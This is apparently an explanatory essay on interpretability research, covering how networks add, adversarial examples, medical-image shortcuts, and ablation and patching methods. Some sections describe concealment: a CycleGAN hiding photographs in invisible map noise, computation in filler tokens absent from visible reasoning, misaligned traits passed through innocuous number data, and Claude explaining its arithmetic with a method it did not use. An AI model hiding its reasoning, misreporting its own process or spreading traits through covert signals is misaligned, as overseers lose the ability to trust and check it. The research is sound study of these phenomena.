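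Most networks in the experiment used neither of the two famous methods, even though the task was simple. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong's group and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, whereas a true clock should produce a circle. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock is possible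 in theory but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also fits both kinds into one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 11. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every circle's set.

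The disagreement is partly about how much detail two networks must share to count as running the same algorithm. The strong evidence for a common disc weakens the claim that small design changes lead to completely different algorithms. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume in their mathematical argument that each neuron responds to the inputs in simple waves, so the argument does not by itself explain the networks without circles.

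### What a single neuron contributes

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, looked at the same task neuron by neuron. They trained networks with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency *w* and one offset *φ*, so that its input was proportional to

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*)

and it supported each answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2*φ*). This support depends on the neuron's offset, which has nothing to do with the sum, so one neuron alone is a poor guide. But the offsets of the neurons at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle. If the neurons square their inputs, a simplification that He and colleagues use in their theory, the terms that contain *φ* cancel when we average over the group. What remains is:

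½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))

When the network computes 10 + 3, all the frequencies added together give the most support to 13 and half as much to each of 20 and 6 (twice 10 and twice 3). The method always gives some support to two wrong answers, but the right answer gets more. He et al. compare the process to a majority vote.

No single neuron in this network does the addition, and none is dedicated to a particular answer. Even a neuron's frequency depends partly on chance. In the mathematical analysis, the random starting weights determine which of several frequencies comes to dominate each neuron during training.

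### How language models add

Language models, which learn arithmetic from text, also represent numbers with waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the representation as a helix, which combines positions on circles with a position along a line. It concludes that three models use the clock method, mainly because a helix for the sum appears inside them. But the pizza method also produces a circle for the sum, so this evidence does not show how the models compute it.

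Similar waves appear in many language models, but *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that other aspects of the representation depend on the data, the architecture, the optimiser and how the model splits numbers into tokens. In models trained only to add, circles form reliably if the answer spans several tokens, because each token then requires a sum modulo 1,000. If the answer is a single token, the representation varies with the optimiser.

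*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, where rotating August by six steps would also give February.

Feucht and colleagues showed this with *activation patching*, copying internal values from one run of a network into another. When they copied the values for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model does contain the circle of months but does not use it for this calculation, so an inspector who stopped after finding the circle would have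 described the wrong method.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the group with period 2 indicates that the answer is even, and the groups with periods 5 and 20 indicate that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and by 20. The groups with longer periods separate 22 from 2, 42, 62 and 82. Two neurons distinguish odd from even, and ablating only them made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

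Nikankin and colleagues (2024), as cited by Kumar and colleagues, describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of *heuristics*, rules of thumb that each apply only in certain cases, such as when the result falls in a certain range. This description overlaps with the one based on waves. A neuron that becomes active for every sum ending in 2 implements a rule of thumb about last digits, and it is also part of a wave with a period of 10.

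Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude found that it added 36 and 59 using two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out exactly that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. Explanations like this are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model can produce one without having used the method, which makes the explanation weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

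Carrying is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model writes the leftmost digit first. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the first digit of the answer also depends on the columns to the right. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, which together make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The whole-number part, 1, is the carry, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

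In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the model estimates the 1.51 as a continuous quantity, with some noise, and then rounds it down to get the carry. A small error at 1.51 leaves the carry at 1, but at 1.98 it can raise the carry to 2 and make the digit one too high. When they gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems with three 10-digit numbers, its errors were concentrated near the points where the carry changes, as the proposal predicts. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal values could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one.

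An ordinary electronic adder has no equivalent of a number that is almost large enough to carry. Someone who assumed the model worked like an adder would have no reason to test sums close to a threshold, where the model is most likely to fail.

### Fractured and entangled representations

The two networks described earlier that drew the same skull raise the possibility that this kind of disorder is common. Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if separate mechanisms handle what should be a single idea, as when a network counts bricks one way and apples another. They call it *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind.

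Varying one weight at a time had different effects in the two skull networks. In the network that Picbreeder's visitors had bred, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and most changes kept the left and right sides matched. In the network trained to copy the skull, changing a weight produced only meaningless distortions. The difference probably reflects the order in which the networks developed their features. The Picbreeder network's ancestors became symmetric long before they produced anything like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. The other network was trained directly on the finished image and had no symmetric pattern in any layer before the last.

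Kumar and colleagues checked whether the disorder was an artifact of how they examined the neurons. It remained when they examined other directions in the trained network's activity, and when they trained networks with a standard activation function. They also cite an earlier experiment that used evolution to reproduce given Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which supports their view that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice of optimiser.

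There are good reasons not to generalise from this to language models. The trained network had to reproduce only one image, so a general rule about symmetry would have helped it little. Language models are trained on a huge number of sums, and with one shared mechanism for addition they don't have to learn each kind separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured representation. They suggest testing this by training a network on many different skulls, but have not done so.

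Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is also mostly about behaviour. In three attempts at each question, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always wrongly gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals. Six attempts are very few, and the inference would be doubtful even with more, because GPT-3 could use the same mechanism for both and still get the animals wrong through an error before or after it.

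Feucht and colleagues found an example of this in Llama. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When they copied the internal values from questions it had got wrong into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month. Judged only by its answers, it would have seemed unable to add when the question was about months.

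Evidence from inside a model is more convincing. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked the board, but apparently with many narrow rules instead of the general rules of the game. One rule applied only if a player had just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 were occupied. Fracture therefore does occur in transformers, but the results for Llama suggest that it is not universal, since the same neurons add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

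### Networks with recognisable parts

Some learned parts have a single, familiar job. Image-recognition networks regularly learn to detect edges in their first layers, much as engineers' hand-written filters do. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that clearly detect curves, and similar curve detectors appear in other vision networks. They find that neurons with one clear job are much rarer in language models.

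Even in language models, a behaviour may depend on a small fraction of the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts that accounts for the behaviour. The behaviour should survive when all the neurons outside the circuit are set to their average values, and disappear when the neurons inside it are set to theirs. A circuit of about 200 of the model's more than 400,000 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly.

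Many researchers had thought that individual neurons had too many mixed roles to be useful for finding circuits, and had used sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this belief to earlier comparisons that used a layer's outputs, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activity together. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. Adding a better method for estimating each neuron's influence made the neuron circuits as small as those built from autoencoder features.

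This is consistent with superposition, because a behaviour can depend on only 200 neurons while each of those neurons also takes part in many other behaviours. In the pentagon, storing feature 2 takes only two neurons, but both also help store other features. An inspector who has found a small circuit knows where to look for one behaviour, but not what else those neurons do or whether another circuit would explain the behaviour equally well.

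Evolution can also produce systems with clear parts when the goal keeps changing. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs, treated as two pairs. One goal was to report whether the inputs differed within both pairs, and another was to report whether they differed within at least one pair. With a fixed goal, evolution usually produced tangled circuits. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between the goals, it produced circuits with a separate module for comparing each pair. After a switch, these circuits only had to change the part that combined the results, while tangled circuits would have needed more extensive changes.

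Training a language model resembles these changing goals in that many different tasks share the same steps. Questions about months, weekdays and plain numbers all require addition, which may be why Llama learned one mechanism for all of them. A task that has little in common with others creates no pressure to learn a shared mechanism. If this explanation is right, inspectors should expect cleaner parts for common operations than for rare ones. However, the experiments on Llama did not test how its shared mechanism arose.

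## Signals that look meaningless to people

Learned systems can also depend on patterns in their data that people cannot see or would dismiss as noise. Photographs and medical scans contain such patterns before training, and networks produce others in generated images, rows of dots and lists of random-looking numbers. These signals are also unintended components, but someone inspecting the data may see nothing unusual.

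### A training set with the wrong labels

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. For example, a changed photograph of a dog may look the same to people, but the network labels it "cat". Researchers had tended to regard such errors as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance patterns in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that the errors arise because networks use patterns that really do predict the label but are easy to change.

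"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as *useful* if it is correlated with the correct label, and *robust* if it remains so after an adversary has changed the image as much as the rules allow. Suppose that every picture of a cat contains a faint texture with a strength of +0.01, and every picture of a dog contains the same texture with a strength of −0.01. The texture identifies cats perfectly. But an adversary who may change it by 0.02 can give a dog the texture of a cat without anyone seeing the difference, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favor ears over textures.

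To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object:

1. They took a picture, such as a dog, and chose a target label, such as "cat".
2. They changed the picture very slightly so that an ordinary trained network would label it "cat".
3. They put the changed picture into the new training set with the label "cat".

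The new set of pictures looks mislabelled to people. A fresh network was trained on it and then tested on ordinary pictures with the correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The experiment was repeated with a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
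| Changed pictures, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, same target for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would misclassify every ordinary dog as a cat. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the faint patterns added in step 2, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

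Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that had been trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly resistant network, so vulnerability to these changes comes partly from the data, not just the training method. Their account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same faint patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network.

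Critics have since narrowed the claim. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the changed pictures can contain slight traces of the target's visible features, and that a network can gain a little accuracy from these traces when the targets are random. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with fixed targets controls for this, because its visible features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised a stronger objection by presenting adversarial examples that teach a network nothing useful for normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that use non-robust features.

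The title of the original paper overstates the result, and according to its own footnotes, adversarial examples may have other causes. But the finding that networks can classify normal images using patterns invisible to people still stands. An explanation of such a network based only on ears and tails therefore leaves out part of what the network uses.

### Shortcuts in medical images

People can often see a misleading signal without suspecting that a network relies on it. A *shortcut* is a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but should have no bearing on the task. For instance, a network trained to detect enlarged hearts may learn to look for pacemakers, because patients with enlarged hearts are more likely to have them.

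Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, measured how much networks could learn from the wrong parts of a chest X-ray. They used 93,203 images from the PadChest collection to study five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They scored the networks by *AUC*, the probability that a network rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

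For all five conditions, networks trained on full X-rays did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs. This may be because the lung-only images look less like normal X-rays. But when Sourget and colleagues trained networks on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a simple formula based on the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached only 0.60.

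A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs masked out found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, and one was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. On X-rays from another collection, the networks trained without the lung area scored between 0.52 and 0.58, while those trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. Much of the networks' apparent skill therefore depended on which collection the X-rays came from.

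Masking parts of an image can fail to reveal a shortcut that lies in the region doctors examine. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc in photographs of the eye, and networks did little better than guess when the disc was masked. But the networks seem to have used the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, a network trained on discs separated them perfectly from the healthy ones.

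### Checking a network for a list of suspected shortcuts

An inspector who suspects particular shortcuts can look for them inside the network. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict a concept, such as the patient's sex, from a layer's values. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. If a network relies on sex, and income is correlated with sex in the data, a probe for income will succeed even if the network doesn't use income.

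Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, published a method that considers all the concepts together:

1. It finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of the layer's values that vary together most strongly.
2. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds very little.
3. Within each pair, it gives the concept with the largest weight credit for everything that concept explains. Each further concept gets credit only for what it adds.

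Suppose sex alone explains 30% of the variation in a layer, income alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 31%. Probes would detect both. ICON would attribute 30% of the variation to sex and 1% to income, and leave the other 69% unexplained. The list of concepts also includes the correct answer, so ICON attributes little of the variation to a concept that is merely correlated with the answer.

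Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-cancer networks by inserting an artificial microscope lens into pictures. They audited a network trained on pictures without the lens, using pictures in which the lens was strongly correlated with melanoma. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the lens, while the probe's figure reached 12%. For networks trained on pictures in which the lens did indicate melanoma, ICON's figure rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43%.

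Researchers used ICON to examine a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were not correlated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's result, but the new training set was only a subsample, and training on less data can also reduce accuracy.

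ICON's rule for shared credit prevents false alarms, but it can also understate a second concept that the network uses. The method assumes that concepts are stored linearly, and it cannot find a concept missing from its list. In a network that estimated age from brain scans, 22% of the variation in the final prediction remained unexplained. ICON cannot show whether such a remainder comes from a missing concept or one stored nonlinearly.

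### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the test data come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its pneumonia patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else standing at a fixed one. Network A learns to recognise pneumonia, and network B learns to recognise images from the portable machine. Both score 100% on the hospital's images. At another hospital, which uses portable machines for everybody, network B diagnoses pneumonia in every patient.

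The training data and the score do not determine which of the two networks the developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem, which is called *underspecification*. The same problem arose with the two weights that only have to add up to 3, but here the choice between solutions affects patients.

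*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) exposes the problem by training several models on the same task so that they score about the same on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models the method finds, the less the data determine how a model should do the task. The paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that the model with the best score on familiar data is not reliably the best on unfamiliar data. Even a model that does well on unfamiliar data may rely on something that happens to hold there too. Further information about the task helps. In the example, X-rays of healthy people in bed would distinguish network A from network B.

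### A photograph stored in a map

Networks can also write faint signals themselves. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) describe training it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turned a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turned a map *y* into a photograph. Two further networks penalised results that did not look like real maps or real photographs. A second penalty applied when an image changed on its way there and back:

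loss = ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖

This penalty was meant to make the map show the same streets and buildings as the photograph. But a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and nobody could recover the original from it. Yet CycleGAN returned almost exactly the original photograph. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the map.

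The generated map stored the missing details as tiny variations in brightness. People cannot distinguish a brightness of 200 from 201 on a scale of 0 to 255, so an area that looks plain grey can store one yes-or-no answer in every pixel. CycleGAN's actual encoding is more complicated. Chu and colleagues made traces of it visible by increasing the map's contrast.

A faint pattern kept both penalties in the loss low. If *F* had drawn the dots visibly, the map would have looked fake, and if *F* had left them out, *G* could not have restored them.

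Chu and colleagues confirmed the explanation by damaging the maps. Random noise of only about 3 brightness levels spoiled the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm. *G* was therefore getting most of its information from the fine pattern rather than the map people see.

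The pattern works much like an adversarial example, since a tiny change to the map makes *G* produce a particular photograph. But here training also adjusted *G* to respond to such changes, and as training went on, smaller and smaller changes were enough. Chu and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a loss depends on one network's output passing through another. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used a filter that removes fine detail to suppress the hidden signal in a CycleGAN that generates microscope images of cell nuclei. A network trained on the resulting images was better at finding nuclei.

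### Dots that help a language model calculate

Language models often answer better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested whether the content of these steps matters by replacing them with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. On certain artificial tasks, transformers could do as well with dots as with a chain of thought. The commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on common tests.

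Dots can help because each one gives the transformer another position at which to calculate, and later positions can use the results. But dots don't let a result from a late layer return to an early layer, which is possible when the model writes the result out and processes it as new input.

Some newer models benefit from filler text without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

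| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

To find out whether the models used the dots, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored values at the dots' positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then typically rose from about 96th to 11th among DeepSeek V3's possible answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it outright. The dots' positions therefore hold information about the particular question, unlike attention sinks, whose huge values researchers could replace with constants without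 harm.

The content of the internal vectors is also fairly easy to read. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first usually appeared in the vectors at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

The benefit depends on several conditions:

- **Position:** Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.
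- **Order:** Scrambled letters or numbers helped less than regular sequences, by about 10 percentage points in the task with one fact. Very long filler also became less useful.
- **Model:** Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, gained slightly on the letter task and nothing on addition.
- **Task and prompt:** *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B stayed near 0% on a set of arithmetic problems with any filler. On multiplication, where it scored about 90% without filler, the names of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to almost nothing, because it stopped giving short answers. Random numbers did harm on their own but helped when the prompt included ten worked examples.

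### Learning from the wrong reasoning

Researchers have also trained models on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems with step-by-step solutions from a formal solver, so that a program could check every step. Models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on answers alone, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the correct answer. Models trained on unrelated steps did about as well overall as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

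Pretrained models can show the same effect. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen models further trained to answer questions did better with incorrect steps than with correct ones. It also cites work by Li and colleagues in which a small model learned mathematics and coding from a noisy version of another model's reasoning, with little loss in performance.

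These results show that written steps can improve a model's answers without being correct, but they don't explain why. The extra positions may help, as dots do, or the model may benefit from a regular format. Written steps can also reflect the model's calculation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the chain of equations, Brauer and colleagues found each value in the model's internal vectors just before the model wrote it down. A reader with only the text cannot tell whether the steps reflect the calculation, just as Claude's textbook account of its addition did not mention the two paths it had used.

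### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text written by another, the *teacher*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that the text never mentions. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before training.

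A control student learned from numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction about owls, which rules out training on numbers in general as the cause. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

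Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or correct solutions to math problems. Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked could reliably find the trait in the data.

The numbers' effect depends on which models the teacher and student are based on. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version that Nature published in 2026, states that the teacher and student must have the same or "behaviourally matched"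 base models.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the starting point matters. Let its number output be *a* + *b* and its liking for owls be *a*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = *b* = 0. The owl instruction in effect changes the teacher's *a* to 1, so its number output becomes 1. Training the student to match this output by gradient descent moves both weights equally, to *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls, although it was trained only on a number. If a student starts with *a* = −2 and *b* = 4 instead, the same training moves its weights to −2.5 and 3.5, which reduces its liking for owls.

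Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. If both models start from the same weights, training the student on any output of the teacher with one small enough step of gradient descent moves it towards the teacher. The reason is easiest to see with a squared error. Let **v** be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let *J* be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The outputs then differ by about *J***v**, and the training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J***v**. The part of this step along **v** is proportional to |*J***v**|², which is never negative. The theorem does not establish how far the student moves, or whether anyone would notice the change after a full training run.

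In open models the effect turns out to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point out that the original experiments on open models used *LoRA*, a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be, and *α* sets its size. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each training prompt began with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen. The table shows how often the student's answers mentioned wolves after training. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

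| LoRA rank | Tested with the same instruction | Tested without an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a medium rank and disappeared with ordinary training of all the weights. For other animals it peaked at other ranks, so the original experiments, which used only rank 8, missed some of these peaks. In tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect came from LoRA's changes at a single word of the instruction, "Qwen". When the changes were switched off only at that word, very little of the effect remained.

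This evidence does not show that the whole phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the strong results for GPT-4.1 also depend on LoRA. The theorem applies to gradient descent in general. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher, even though it was trained on no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for them.

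The effect is also easy to miss because it depends on context. Someone who tested the rank-32 student without the standard instruction would have seen mentions of wolves rise only from 8.9% to 12.9% and might have concluded that the numbers were harmless.

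## Finding out what a part does by removing or replacing it

Someone who looks only at a system's data and answers can miss what the system depends on. Researchers can also change something inside the system and watch the output, as Thompson did when he clamped the cells of his chip. They do the same with the neurons and attention heads of language models, where a program can set any internal number to any value. These experiments are easy to run but hard to interpret, because they can make a part that matters look idle or a part that the network doesn't normally use look important.

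### Zero, mean and resample ablation

There are three common ways to ablate a part of a neural network:

- **Zero ablation** sets its value to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation** gives it the value it had on some other input, usually a random one.

Suppose a neuron has the value 12 when a statement is true and 10 when it is false, and later layers use the difference to answer "True" or "False". Mean ablation sets the neuron to 11, which removes the difference and changes little else. Resample ablation sets it to 12 or 10, so the later layers receive the wrong signal about half the time. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value it never has in normal use.

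Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If *m* is the midpoint of the neuron's two values, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one, then setting the neuron to *v* amounts to a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −11 for the true statement and +11 for the false one. The experimenter meant to remove the signal, but zero ablation makes it 11 times as large in both cases and also reverses it for the true statement.

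Zero ablation also removes any constant that later layers rely on. This is why setting Llama 2's massive activations to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their averages did no harm.

### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching tests for a particular piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with this example:

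1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the value of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that part the stored value.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the part probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch leaves most of the other information in place.

A patched value affects everything that comes after it, which can hide how it reaches the output. Head A might act through a later neuron B, or it might act directly while B reads A's signal and only strengthens or weakens the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these arrangements. *Path patching* distinguishes them by letting the new value reach only one chosen later part. Holding the normalisation's divisor fixed isolated the entropy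 neurons' route in a similar way.

### Comparing a circuit with the whole model

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one small task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off just after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Some of the heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

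Arora and colleagues score their two tests of a circuit, which ablate first everything outside it and then the circuit itself, with these formulas:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

completeness = (*m*(everything else) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is an average score, such as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and "nothing" means every part is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8, and the fully ablated model scores 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

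A circuit can match the model's average without matching it on each prompt. Suppose the model's logit gaps on two prompts are 6 and −2, so it gets the second one wrong. A circuit with gaps of 2 and 2 has the same average and a faithfulness of 1, but it gets both prompts right.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that this happens with published circuits. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but only 15.2% of those that the model got wrong. Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

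Errors are often close calls that a small disturbance can reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The difference shrank in several other tasks but persisted in IOI. They then put some of the omitted heads back at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 such additions, the share of errors reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had explained fairly well how GPT-2 gets the name right, but it omitted much of what causes the model's errors, which usually interest an inspector more.

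The type of ablation also affects the result. With resample ablation, the same 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the errors but matched only 91.2% of the correct answers.

### Parts that look idle because others compensate

Suppose a system's output is max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two internal values, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 4.

| Set to zero | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| *a* | 4 | 1 |
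| *b* | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

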